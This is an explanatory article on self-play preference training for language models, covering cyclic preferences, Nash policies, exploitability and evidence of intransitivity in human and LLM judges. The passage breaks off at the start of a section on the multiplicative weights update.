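# Cycling, convergence and Nash averaging in self-play preference training of language models

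## What is a preference game between two language models?

Self-play preference training is a family of methods for adjusting a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, after its initial training on text. The model and a rival answer the same prompts, and a judge picks the better answer in each pair. The rival may be an earlier version of the same model. The judge may be a group of people, but it is often another model that imitates people's choices. Training then makes the model more likely to give answers like the winning ones.

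Researchers model this contest as a two-player game, largely because the judge's preferences may form a cycle in which answer A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. No single answer is then best. Cycles also make a rising win rate hard to interpret, since a model can keep beating its last opponent without getting better overall.

### The ordinary recipe and its single score

The game is an alternative to an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces RLHF to work from 2011 on inferring an agent's goal from comparisons between behaviours rather than writing it by hand, since hand-written goals are hard to specify and agents find loopholes in them. In RLHF for language models, people choose between two responses to a prompt. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model,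 which gives every response a single number, and then train the language model to produce responses with high numbers.

The fit usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ and $y'$ are the responses, $r$ is the score, and the sign $\succ$ reads "beats". Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Chess players use the same formula on a different scale, the Elo rating:

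$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 200 Elo points means a 76% chance of winning, and 400 points means 91%. One unit of $r$ equals about 174 Elo points. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Deviation Ratings* that Elo is popular because you can predict roughly who will win from two ratings.

Scores cannot, however, represent circular preferences, where A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. Under the formula, A beats B more than half the time only if A has the higher score, so a circle would need $r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)$, which is impossible. The formula also excludes some preferences that contain no circle. If A beats B at odds of three to one, and B beats C at the same odds, then A has to beat C at nine to one. If a judge instead prefers A to C at only three to one, the judge's preferences are still transitive, but no set of scores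 fits them.

Developers can still fit scores to circular data. Suppose Ana ranks three colours red, blue, green; Bob ranks them green, red, blue; and Carla ranks them blue, green, red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. The best-fitting scores are equal, so which colour comes out ahead depends on noise in the data. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) isolated this mechanism in a toy experiment, using a circle of this kind with 2,048 synthetic comparisons and a small open model, Gemma 2. The model trained in the ordinary way answered "green" every time. A second copy, trained by treating the comparisons as a game, answered with each colour about a third of the time.

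Their other example has no cycle. Two people out of five rank red first, then green, then blue; the other three rank blue first, then red, then green. A majority prefers blue to each of the others. Yet if the data cover all pairs equally, red gets the highest score, because it wins seven of its ten individual comparisons and blue wins six. Red scores higher because all five people prefer it to green. With green removed, blue gets the highest score, and the models trained by the ordinary recipe also switched from red to blue. A fitted score therefore depends on which other responses are in the data.

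### The game

A preference game drops the score and keeps the comparison. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, set it up as follows. A policy $\pi$ is a language model seen as a rule that gives each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. The judge is a function $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$, which one can read as the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$ to $y'$. It has to meet one condition:

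$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) + P(y' \succ y \mid x) = 1$$

The condition fails when there are ties or when the judge favours whichever answer comes first. Counting a tie as half a win for each side and showing each pair in random order fix these problems.

Each of the two players now chooses a policy, and each receives its win rate, averaged over prompts and over the responses that the two policies produce:

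$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi'}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big]$$

The two win rates always add up to one, so whatever one player gains the other loses, and a policy playing against itself scores exactly 50%. The aim is to find

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

The solution is the policy that does best against its own worst-case opponent, which can be a different opponent for each policy. Training against one fixed opponent achieves less, because it only produces a policy that does well against that opponent.

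### Nash policies and exploitability

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices, one for each player, such that neither player can gain by changing their own choice alone. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example, with a win scoring 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. A player who always throws rock scores 0 against paper. A player who mixes rock and paper evenly does better, but still averages only ¼ against an opponent who always throws paper. Choosing among the three moves at random, each a third of the time, averages ½ against any opponent, so when both players do this, neither can gain by changing.

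That such a safe mixture exists in every game of this sort follows from the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. Imagine that one player has to announce a strategy first. Announcing "rock" is fatal. Announcing "a third each" gives nothing away, because the opponent learns the probabilities and not the throw. The theorem generalises this: in a two-player game with finitely many moves and a constant total payoff, going first costs nothing as long as players may randomise, so

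$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi') = \min_{\pi'}\max_{\pi} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

In a preference game, the opponent can always copy $\pi$ and score ½, so the left side of the minimax equation is at most ½. The first player can likewise copy $\pi'$, so the right side is at least ½. Since the two sides are equal, both must be ½. Some policy, the Nash policy, therefore wins at least half the time against every other policy under the given judge.

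A language model already randomises, because it samples its responses. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a mixture of several policies is itself a policy, with the averaged probabilities. They add that if a true reward underlies the preferences, the game's solution is also the best policy for that reward.

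The mixture need not be even. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses and three groups of people, where each group has one firm preference and is otherwise indifferent. In the example, 30% of people prefer the second response to the first, 35% prefer the first to the third, and 35% prefer the third to the second. The second response therefore beats the first 65% of the time, while the first beats the third and the third beats the second 67.5% of the time each. The Nash policy gives the first two responses 35% each and the third 30%, and it scores exactly 50% against each response. A fitted reward ranks the first response slightly ahead, so the ordinary recipe would produce that response every time. If the 30% group grew to a little over a third of the population, the ordinary recipe would switch to the second response, while the Nash mixture would barely change.

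Exploitability puts a number on the difference. It is how far above 50% the best possible opponent can score:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} P(\pi' \succ \pi) - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The policy that always gives the first response has an exploitability of 15 percentage points, always throwing rock has 50, and a Nash policy has zero. Some papers report a "duality gap" instead. Under the definition in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the gap is twice the exploitability in this game. For a real language model, nobody can search every opponent, so a measured exploitability is only a lower bound, set by the strongest opponent found so far.

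A player can have a high win rate against one opponent and still be highly exploitable. For example, a player who moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock beats their previous choice every time, but their exploitability stays at 50 points.

### What the 50% guarantee covers

The guarantee protects a Nash policy from losing on average, but it doesn't ensure that the policy beats weak opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, the even mixture scores only 50% against a player who always throws rock, while paper would win every time. The guarantee also doesn't cover individual responses. When preferences form a cycle, each response loses to another one, and only the mixture is safe against every opponent.

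The guarantee also holds only for one particular judge. If that judge rewards length or flattery, the Nash policy will be long-winded or flattering. Developers also do not know the judge's preference probabilities exactly. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that most existing analyses assume a fixed and known game, whereas in practice developers estimate the game from a limited number of comparisons. A policy that cannot be beaten in the estimated game may therefore be beatable in the real one.

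A good average win rate can also hide prompts on which a trained model does badly, because training only approximates the Nash policy. An exact Nash policy wins at least 50% of the time on every prompt, since otherwise an opponent could copy it on the other prompts and beat it on the weak one. Even for an exact Nash policy, the average hides differences between people. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, observe that a response that some people love and others hate can have the same expected payoff as one that nearly everyone finds acceptable.

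A more basic objection, made in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026), is that planning for an adversarial opponent is more pessimistic than maximising a reward, and that it is not always clear why one would want this when fine-tuning a model. The objection has some force when preferences are circular, since users are not trying to find the one reply that beats the model's. The five-person example mainly raises a different problem. The game picks blue because three of the five people prefer it to anything else, although the other two rank it last and nobody ranks red last. Which colour a model ought to give is an old dispute about voting that the minimax theorem does not settle.

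### Staying near a reference policy

Developers seldom play the bare game. They add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\mu$, typically the model as it stood before preference training. Munos and colleagues give two reasons: the judge may be more accurate on responses like those the reference policy produces, and the reference may be a policy already known to be safe. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

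$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \mu) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as $\pi$ favours responses that $\mu$ rarely gives. If $\mu$ splits evenly between two responses and $\pi$ always gives one of them, the divergence is $\log 2$, about 0.69. With several prompts, one averages over them. Each player pays for their own distance, at a rate $\tau$:

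$$P_\tau(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\mu) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi',\mu)$$

The payoffs still add up to one, and Munos and colleagues prove that this version has exactly one Nash equilibrium, whereas the bare game can have several. On each prompt the solution satisfies

$$\pi^*_\tau(y) \propto \mu(y)\, \exp\!\big(P(y \succ \pi^*_\tau)/\tau\big)$$

so a response gains probability according to how often it beats the equilibrium policy itself. A large $\tau$ keeps the model close to the reference, and a small one brings it close to a solution of the bare game.

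The penalty weakens the guarantee, which now applies to the penalised payoff. Rearranging the formula gives

$$P(\pi^*_\tau \succ \pi) \ge \tfrac{1}{2} - \tau\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\mu) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau,\mu)\big]$$

A rival model whose divergence from the reference is no larger than that of $\pi^*_\tau$ still cannot beat $\pi^*_\tau$ more than half the time, but a rival with a larger divergence can. With $\tau = 0.1$, a rival whose divergence is larger by 2 could win up to 70% of comparisons. A claim that a model has reached "the Nash equilibrium" is therefore incomplete unless it gives the size of the penalty.

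### Older names for the same solution

Voting theorists call this solution a maximal lottery, a set of probabilities over candidates that no other such set beats in expected votes. Germain Kreweras proposed it in 1965, and Fishburn (1984) arrived at it independently in *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons*. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) explain in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* that Kreweras used only the winner of each pairing, while Fishburn's version also allows for the margin. The preference game uses margins. In the example with the 30% group, Kreweras's rule would give each response exactly a third.

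Brandl and colleagues also proved that, among probabilistic voting rules that meet some mild background conditions, only maximal lotteries satisfy both of the following consistency conditions. First, if two separate electorates would accept the same lottery, the combined electorate must accept it too. Second, adding variants of one candidate must not change the other candidates' chances, and the variants must share their candidate's probability as they would in a vote among themselves. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extends the proof to the standard setting with a finite number of voters. The condition on variants suits language models because they can phrase one answer in many ways.

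Computer scientists came to the idea from web search, where a click shows which of two rankings a user prefers but little about how good either is. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) named the solution a von Neumann winner and defined it by the 50% guarantee. Munos and colleagues then applied it to language models and ran experiments on text summarisation. Maura-Rivero and colleagues later showed that the unpenalised version of Munos and colleagues' objective yields the maximal lottery, provided that indifferent people choose at random.

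Swamy and colleagues showed that, because the game is symmetric, developers do not need to train two rival models. A single policy can approach the solution by learning against itself with a suitable algorithm, which makes self-play attractive. Their proof applies to the average of all the policies from the training run and does not establish where the final policy ends up. Their own experiments used simulated control tasks.

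## Do people and model judges really have cyclic preferences?

The case for a preference game rests partly on the claim that preferences are cyclic. A cycle can arise because one person chooses inconsistently, because individually consistent people disagree in a way that creates a cycle when their votes are added up, or because a judge makes errors. The cause matters because extra labels average out random errors but don't remove a cycle that comes from real disagreement.

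### Single people

The classic evidence comes from Kenneth May's *Intransitivity, Utility, and the Aggregation of Preference Patterns* (1954). May asked 62 students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. One was very intelligent, plain and well off, another was intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and the third was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. Seventeen students had cyclic preferences, choosing the partner in each pair who was better on two of the three qualities. Their cycles all ran in the same direction, whereas random errors would have produced cycles in both directions.

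Amos Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, found cyclic preferences among gambles. Each gamble in a series of five offered a slightly larger prize than the next, with a slightly smaller chance of winning it. When people compared neighbouring gambles, they tended to ignore the small difference in odds and take the larger prize, but when they compared the two ends of the series, the odds differed too much to ignore and they took the safer gamble. Tversky observed this in eight participants he had selected because they showed signs of it in a preliminary session.

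Tversky showed each pair 20 times, since people do not always repeat their choices, and looked for circles in what each person chose more than half the time. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, objected that such a circle does not show a circular preference at any one moment. Suppose someone holds the ranking ABC on one day, BCA on the next and CAB on the day after. That person chooses A over B on two days out of three, B over C on two out of three, and C over A on two out of three, without ever holding a circular preference. There is a limit to what changing one's mind can explain, however. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A", so for such a person

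$$P(A \succ B) + P(B \succ C) + P(C \succ A) \le 2$$

Regenwetter and colleagues reexamined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and found that much of the supposedly intransitive data was consistent with transitive rankings that vary over time. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) raised a similar objection in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, a commentary on a brain-imaging study of the same name. They objected that the original researchers had identified intransitive people with an index that wasn't based on a model of choice.

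Simple counts of transitivity violations are also low. *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research* reports a questionnaire in which 94 students compared motives in pairs and could call a pair equal. About 60% of them never violated transitivity, and the average violation rate was 4%, compared with 52% for random answers. None of these people were comparing chatbot answers, but those can differ in accuracy, brevity and tone much as May's partners differed in looks and money, so cycles like May's are at least possible.

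### Groups of consistent people

Pooling can produce a circle even if nobody is ever inconsistent, as the Marquis de Condorcet observed in 1785. Ana, Bob and Carla, who ranked three colours earlier, are an example:

| Pair | Ana | Bob | Carla | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red or blue | red | red | blue | red, 2–1 |
| Blue or green | blue | green | blue | blue, 2–1 |
| Green or red | red | green | green | green, 2–1 |

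The circle is easily broken. If Bob moved red to first place, red would beat both other colours. Three voters can rank three options in 216 ways, and only 12 of them (5.6%) give a circle.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that if at least three labellers rank $n$ responses, the chance of a majority cycle is at least $1 - c_1e^{-c_2 n}$ for some positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$, which approaches 1 as $n$ grows. They conclude that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences. Their proof assumes that labellers follow a Luce model, in which each response $i$ has a weight $w_i$ and a labeller builds a ranking by drawing responses one at a time, with chances proportional to the weights. It also assumes that all labellers share the same weights, that these stay within fixed bounds, and that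 the number of labellers stays fixed as $n$ grows.

These assumptions weaken the conclusion a good deal. Under a Luce model, the chance that a random labeller ranks $i$ above $j$ is

$$\frac{w_i}{w_i + w_j}$$

which is the Bradley-Terry formula with $r_i = \log w_i$. The population as a whole therefore has no circular preferences, and scores would fit it exactly. The circles come from small panels. If 60% of people prefer one response to another, a panel of three will still vote the other way 35% of the time, while a panel of 101 will do so about 2% of the time. The theorem is a fair warning to developers who ask a few people about a great many responses. It isn't evidence that large groups of people have circular preferences, which would need something like the standing camps of the colour example.

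A cycle among the responses may not affect the Nash policy either. Liu and colleagues also proved that, when no pair is tied and one response beats every other by a majority, the Nash policy always gives that response, even if there are cycles among the others.

Real votes on chatbots look closer to this last case. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) analysed 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. Among the 20 models covered, it found a preference cycle between three low-ranked ones, though its rankings mostly agreed with Elo. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that GPT-4 beat every other model in a selection from the Arena, although the votes violated stricter forms of transitivity. But both results combine votes across many prompts, while preference training compares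 answers to one prompt at a time. Cycles on single prompts can cancel out in the combined votes.

### Model judges

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested whether model judges are transitive on single prompts. They used GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions on which a judge model compares other models' answers. Each judge saw every pair of answers twice in each order, and the researchers averaged its probabilities. They chose four trios of models, some far apart in ability and some close together, and counted the instructions on which a judge's three verdicts broke transitivity.

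| Gaps within the trio | GPT-4-Turbo, near-ties counted as ties | GPT-4-Turbo, no tie band | GPT-3.5-Turbo, near-ties counted as ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no tie band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both large | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| Large, then small | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Small, then large | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| Both small | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

The headline rates, 4–8% for GPT-4-Turbo and 21–23% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, include violations of transitivity that involve ties as well as cycles. Xu and colleagues treated any probability between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, and they counted it as a violation if, for example, A beat B while both tied with C. With ties allowed, three comparisons can come out in 27 ways, of which 14 break transitivity and only two are cycles. Without the tie band, both judges produced cycles on less than 3% of instructions, compared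 with 25% for coin flips, and the large gap between the judges disappeared.

What GPT-3.5-Turbo mostly had was position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. On more than 96% of instructions, swapping the order reversed at least one of its three verdicts. A judge like this can produce a circle without having any preferences at all: if it always picks the answer shown first, and sees A before B, B before C and C before A, it will pick A, then B, then C. Averaging over both orders turns such verdicts into near-ties instead. (A steady bias towards long answers creates no circles, because length is itself a ranking.)

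Answer order also mattered for GPT-4-Turbo. In the closest trio, 217 instructions had verdicts that stayed the same when the answers were swapped, and only one of these broke transitivity, compared with 67 of the other 588. Xu and colleagues argue that position bias is not the only cause because some violations remain without it, but one case in 217 is weak evidence. It's also hard to say how much of the link between position bias and violations is causal, because order sways a judge most easily when two answers are about equally good, and any small error in those comparisons can create a cycle. Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason before answering made it less sensitive to order, yet raised the number of violations in this trio from 68 to 153.

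Xu and colleagues then had GPT-4-Turbo compare 20 whole models with one another. They found no cycle when they averaged its judgments over both orders of the answers. When they kept only one randomly chosen call per comparison, they found a cycle in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

Rankings were unstable even without cycles. AlpacaEval normally ranks models by their win rate against one fixed baseline model. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, only 20% of models kept the same position in every ranking, and any two rankings agreed on 61% of positions on average. For example, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o tied at 50%, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. If all three models fit on a single scale, GPT-4-Turbo would also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. The gap between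 the two OpenAI models therefore depends on whether they are compared directly or through Claude. A win rate measured against a single opponent during training has the same weakness. Comparing every pair of models and fitting Bradley-Terry scores brought the ranking slightly closer to Chatbot Arena's, raising the rank correlation from 95.0% to 96.4% after a correction for length.

### Newer judges and different ways of counting

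Studies from 2026 mostly confirm that circles are a small share of trios. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four models judge eight summaries of each of 30 documents. On coherence, only 0.8–4.1% of trios were circular, but each document has 56 trios, so between a third and a half of the documents had at least one circle. On one document, 17 of Mistral-Small's 56 trios were circular, more than coin flips would give on average. Rearranging the rankings to remove the circles did not consistently bring them closer to human rankings. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports circles in at most 1.7% of trios, and none in four of eight combinations of judge and prompt layout. That count covers only trios in which the judge reached a decision on every pair, so it leaves out many of the comparisons that presentation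 order could sway.

Higher figures often reflect a different denominator. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5, but it excludes trios in which the earlier verdicts already rule out a cycle. Coin flips would score 50% on this measure. In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report 68% for Qwen2.5-Max, but this is the share of responses that belong to any cycle of verdicts, ties included, so a few inconsistent verdicts can put most of the responses to a question in a cycle. When they removed the data behind such cycles and trained a judge on the rest, its rate fell from 64% to 50%, but its agreement with people rose by only 0.6 points.

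A judge that rarely produces cycles can still be unreliable. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) asked three models to prioritise homeless households and emergency patients, two at a time. They measured cycles with a coefficient of consistency, which is 1 when there are no circular trios and 0 when there are as many as possible, and separately checked whether repeated runs gave the same ranking. Llama had the fewest cycles, but Qwen gave the most repeatable rankings. The two measures can differ because a judge could in principle produce a cycle-free ranking on every run but a different one each time, or repeat the same cycle on every run.

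That last possibility would matter most for self-play. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) separates random errors from genuine circles, which can arise when responses have different strengths, and suggests looking for patterns that recur across samples. May's seventeen students roughly passed that test, because their circles all ran in the same direction. The percentages for model judges do not show whether their circles are genuine, because they count both kinds together. But GPT-4-Turbo's circles were most common among closely matched models, which is one reason for caution about self-play training, where a model competes with near copies of itself.

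### Splitting results into a ranking and a circle

The three models in Xu and colleagues' example failed to fit one scale although no circle existed. A method called Hodge decomposition measures such misfits. It works on log-odds, written

$$\ell_{AB} = \ln \frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)}$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, $\ell_{AB} = r_A - r_B$, so the log-odds around any loop cancel:

$$\ell_{AB} + \ell_{BC} + \ell_{CA} = 0$$

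Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves the converse as well: if the sum is zero around every loop, scores that fit exactly exist.

Take an example of Xing's in which A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time. The log-odds are 0.4, 0.4 and 2.0. Going round from A to B to C and back to A gives 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0. Dividing this equally among the three pairs gives a cyclic part of 0.67 each, and what remains is the transitive part:

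| Pair | Log-odds | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.40 | −0.27 | 0.67 |
| B over C | 2.00 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| C over A | −0.40 | −1.07 | 0.67 |

The transitive part corresponds to scores of 1.33 for B, 1.07 for A and 0 for C. B scores highest, although A beats both of the others, because B beats C so heavily. A Bradley-Terry fit gives the same order, and Elo has the same problem because it keeps only the transitive part. So a table can have a large cyclic part even if it contains no circle. In the colour example, every pair has log-odds of 0.69 around the circle and the transitive part is zero, so the fitted scores were equal. For GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, the cyclic part is only 0.06 per pair, or about 1.6 percentage points in an even match.

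With more than three items, the same split comes from choosing the scores that minimize the squared misfit. If some pairs were never compared, part of the misfit may come from cycles of four or more items that can't be explained by cycles among three items whose pairs were all compared.

Xing applied this to human votes from Chatbot Arena and found a cyclic part larger than sampling noise would explain, but does not conclude that voters have circular tastes. In the example above, A is truly better than B, and B than C, by equal steps. The results do not fit a scale because people notice some differences more easily than others. If voters spot a formatting fault at once but miss a subtle factual error, they will produce lopsided win rates of this sort. More votes would not remove the distortion, because it comes from what voters notice.

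### Preference models with room for circles

The most direct way to build a judge that can represent cyclic preferences is to train a model that reads two responses together and predicts the winner, but comparing $K$ responses this way takes on the order of $K^2$ readings. The General Preference Model (GPM) reads each response once and gives it a list of numbers instead of a single score. The simplest version uses two numbers, which can be drawn as an arrow on a page. The log-odds between two responses are the product of the arrows' lengths and the sine of the angle from one to the other. Three arrows of equal length spaced 120 degrees apart therefore form a cycle in which each response beats the next by the same margin.

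Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, point out a limitation. Two numbers cannot represent a circle together with a response that beats all its members, since the winner would need all the losing arrows on one side of it. They show that four numbers can do it, but argue that no fixed number will do for every circle. Their proof of this second claim fixes the arrows of the circle in advance, so it shows that some placements leave no room for a winner, and not that a better placement is impossible. Their own model, the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC), adds an ordinary score to GPM:

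$$\ell(y, y') = r(y) - r(y') + v(y)^\top W v(y')$$

Here $v$ is the list of numbers, and $W$ is a fixed table that makes the last term change sign when the responses swap places. In a test on artificial preferences containing a circle and a clear winner, HRC learned faster than GPM and ended up more accurate. Huang and colleagues built the circles by comparing each pair of responses on a different quality, so the test shows what HRC can represent, but not how often modelling people's preferences requires it.

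On RewardBench 2, a benchmark where a preference model picks the best of four responses, HRC averaged 57.63% when built on the small model Gemma-2B, against 56.40% for the best GPM version and 55.93% for the Bradley-Terry model. On Llama-3.1-8B, HRC scored 70.95% and Bradley-Terry 70.10%. HRC's 1.23-point lead over GPM on Gemma is poor evidence that cycles matter, because the benchmark compares good answers with bad ones, so a model can score well by ranking them correctly. The result is also sensitive to design details. Removing one of HRC's components, a limit on the length of its arrows, lowered the Llama version's score by 0.97 points in one configuration and raised it by 0.58 in another, to 71.25%, the best Llama result. Huang and colleagues emphasize questions with several correct answers, where HRC on Llama led by 0.98 points, or one question out of 102.

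The size of HRC's last term also doesn't measure how cyclic the data are. The term is purely cyclic only if the arrows average to zero. In the trained Gemma version they averaged about (0.13, −0.51), so the "cyclic" part also included some ordinary ranking, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge.

They also trained language models with HRC as the judge, using Dynamic Self-Play Preference Optimization (DSPPO), a self-play method that changes the judge between rounds. In round $t$, DSPPO multiplies the transitive part by $1 + \lambda/\sqrt{t}$ and the cyclic part by $1 - \lambda/\sqrt{t}$. At their preferred setting of $\lambda = 1$, the transitive and cyclic weights are 2 and 0 in the first round, and 1.58 and 0.42 in the third and final round.

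With the Gemma judge, DSPPO reached a length-corrected win rate of 44.75% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 43.00% for HRC with fixed weights and 40.08% for a Bradley-Terry judge. With the Llama judge, the three figures were much closer, at 41.90%, 40.62% and 40.56%, and the DSPPO model scored below the model it started from on MT-Bench, a test of longer conversations. Reversing the schedule on the Llama judge, so that the first round used only the cyclic part, lowered the AlpacaEval result to 38.66%. The schedule changes both how decisive the judge is and what it favors, so this comparison can't separate the two effects, but it suggests that most of the useful signal was in the ranking.

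## Why can self-play circle instead of settling?

In self-play, the opponent changes whenever the model does. An answer that wins against the current policy may lose a few rounds later, because the policy has learned an answer that beats it. If the judge's preferences are circular, so that it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, the model can cycle through those answers indefinitely. Biologists encountered the same problem in animal populations, where the success of one type depends on how common the others are, and much of their mathematics applies here.

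### Populations that play rock-paper-scissors

Suppose type $i$ makes up a share $x_i$ of a population and earns a payoff $A_{ij}$ when it meets type $j$. Under the replicator equation, a type's share grows if it earns more than the population average and shrinks if it earns less:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\big[(Ax)_i - x^\top A x\big]$$

Here $(Ax)_i$ is the average payoff of type $i$ against a random member of the population, and $x^\top A x$ is the average payoff across the population.

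In rock-paper-scissors, let a win gain $w$, a loss cost $l$ and a draw pay nothing. A convenient thing to watch is the product $x_1x_2x_3$, which is largest when the three types are equally common and falls to zero if any of them dies out. The replicator equation gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log(x_1x_2x_3) = (w-l)\big[1 - 3(x_1x_2 + x_2x_3 + x_3x_1)\big]$$

The term in square brackets is zero at the even mix and positive everywhere else. So if a win adds more to the payoff than a loss subtracts, the product keeps rising and the population spirals in towards the even mix. If a win adds less, the population spirals out until some types have almost vanished. If the two are equal, the product never changes, and the population orbits the even mix without spiralling in or out.

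In a preference game, the winner's gain always equals the loser's loss, because when one response wins with probability ½ + $m$, the other wins with probability ½ − $m$. Using a different judge may change the shape of the orbit, but it can't make the orbit spiral inward.

The best-known animal example is the side-blotched lizard, whose males have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange males are aggressive and defeat blue males. Blue males cooperate and defeat yellow males. Yellow males look and behave like females, which lets them sneak past orange males and defeat them. *The rock–paper–scissors game and the evolution of alternative male strategies* (Sinervo and Lively, 1996) fitted a game to field data from the early 1990s, and the model predicted that the three colours would take turns being common. *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity* re-examined the lizards with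 records up to 2013 and confirmed the basic cycle. The replicator equation assumes that offspring inherit their parents' type, and *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game* (Corl, Guzman and colleagues, 2026) has since identified the genetic basis of the three types.

Bacteria show how such a circle can break. According to Stanford News Service's *'Rock-paper-scissors' preserves biodiversity in bacterial neighborhoods*, researchers at Stanford and Yale reported an experiment in 2002 with three strains of *E. coli*. The first strain makes a toxin that kills the second. The second outgrows the third, which resists the toxin but grows more slowly as a result. The third outgrows the first, which is slowed by making the toxin. On plates, where bacteria compete mainly with their neighbours, all three strains survived the whole week, about 66 generations.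 In shaken flasks, only the resistant strain remained at detectable levels. Results were similar on plates when the researchers shuffled the bacteria at each transfer, so the mixing made the difference, not the liquid. The review *Spatial structure* explains that on a plate the strains keep taking patches from one another, so none of them takes over.

In a preference game, each response corresponds to a type, and its probability to the type's share of the population. Self-play resembles the shaken flask because every response competes against the whole policy, not just its neighbours. The analogy fails in three ways. A strain can die out, whereas a language model never gives a response a probability of exactly zero (although a response too rare to be sampled gets no comparisons, which has nearly the same effect). Each lizard type breeds separately, whereas a change to a neural network that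 makes one answer likelier also makes similar answers likelier. Training also moves in separate rounds, which makes the circling worse.

### A game with three responses

*COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) tests several training methods on a game small enough to solve by hand, with one prompt and three possible responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The judge prefers $b$ to $a$ 90% of the time, $c$ to $b$ 90% of the time, and $a$ to $c$ 80% of the time.

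To find the Nash policy, it helps to subtract 50% from each win rate. The margins are then 0.4 for $b$ over $a$, 0.4 for $c$ over $b$, and 0.3 for $a$ over $c$. If the Nash policy uses all three responses, each of them must score exactly 50% against it, since otherwise an opponent could gain by always giving the one that scores more. With probabilities $p_a$, $p_b$ and $p_c$, this means

$$0.3\,p_c = 0.4\,p_b, \qquad 0.4\,p_a = 0.4\,p_c, \qquad 0.4\,p_b = 0.3\,p_a$$

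The middle equation gives $p_a = p_c$, and either of the others gives $p_b = \tfrac34 p_a$. Since the probabilities sum to 1, the Nash policy is (4/11, 3/11, 4/11), or roughly 36%, 27% and 36%. Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so $b$ has the lowest because the margin between $a$ and $c$ is the smallest.

### The multiplicative weights update

Many self-play methods are versions of one simple rule, the multiplicative weights update. It multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows with the response's win rate against the current policy:

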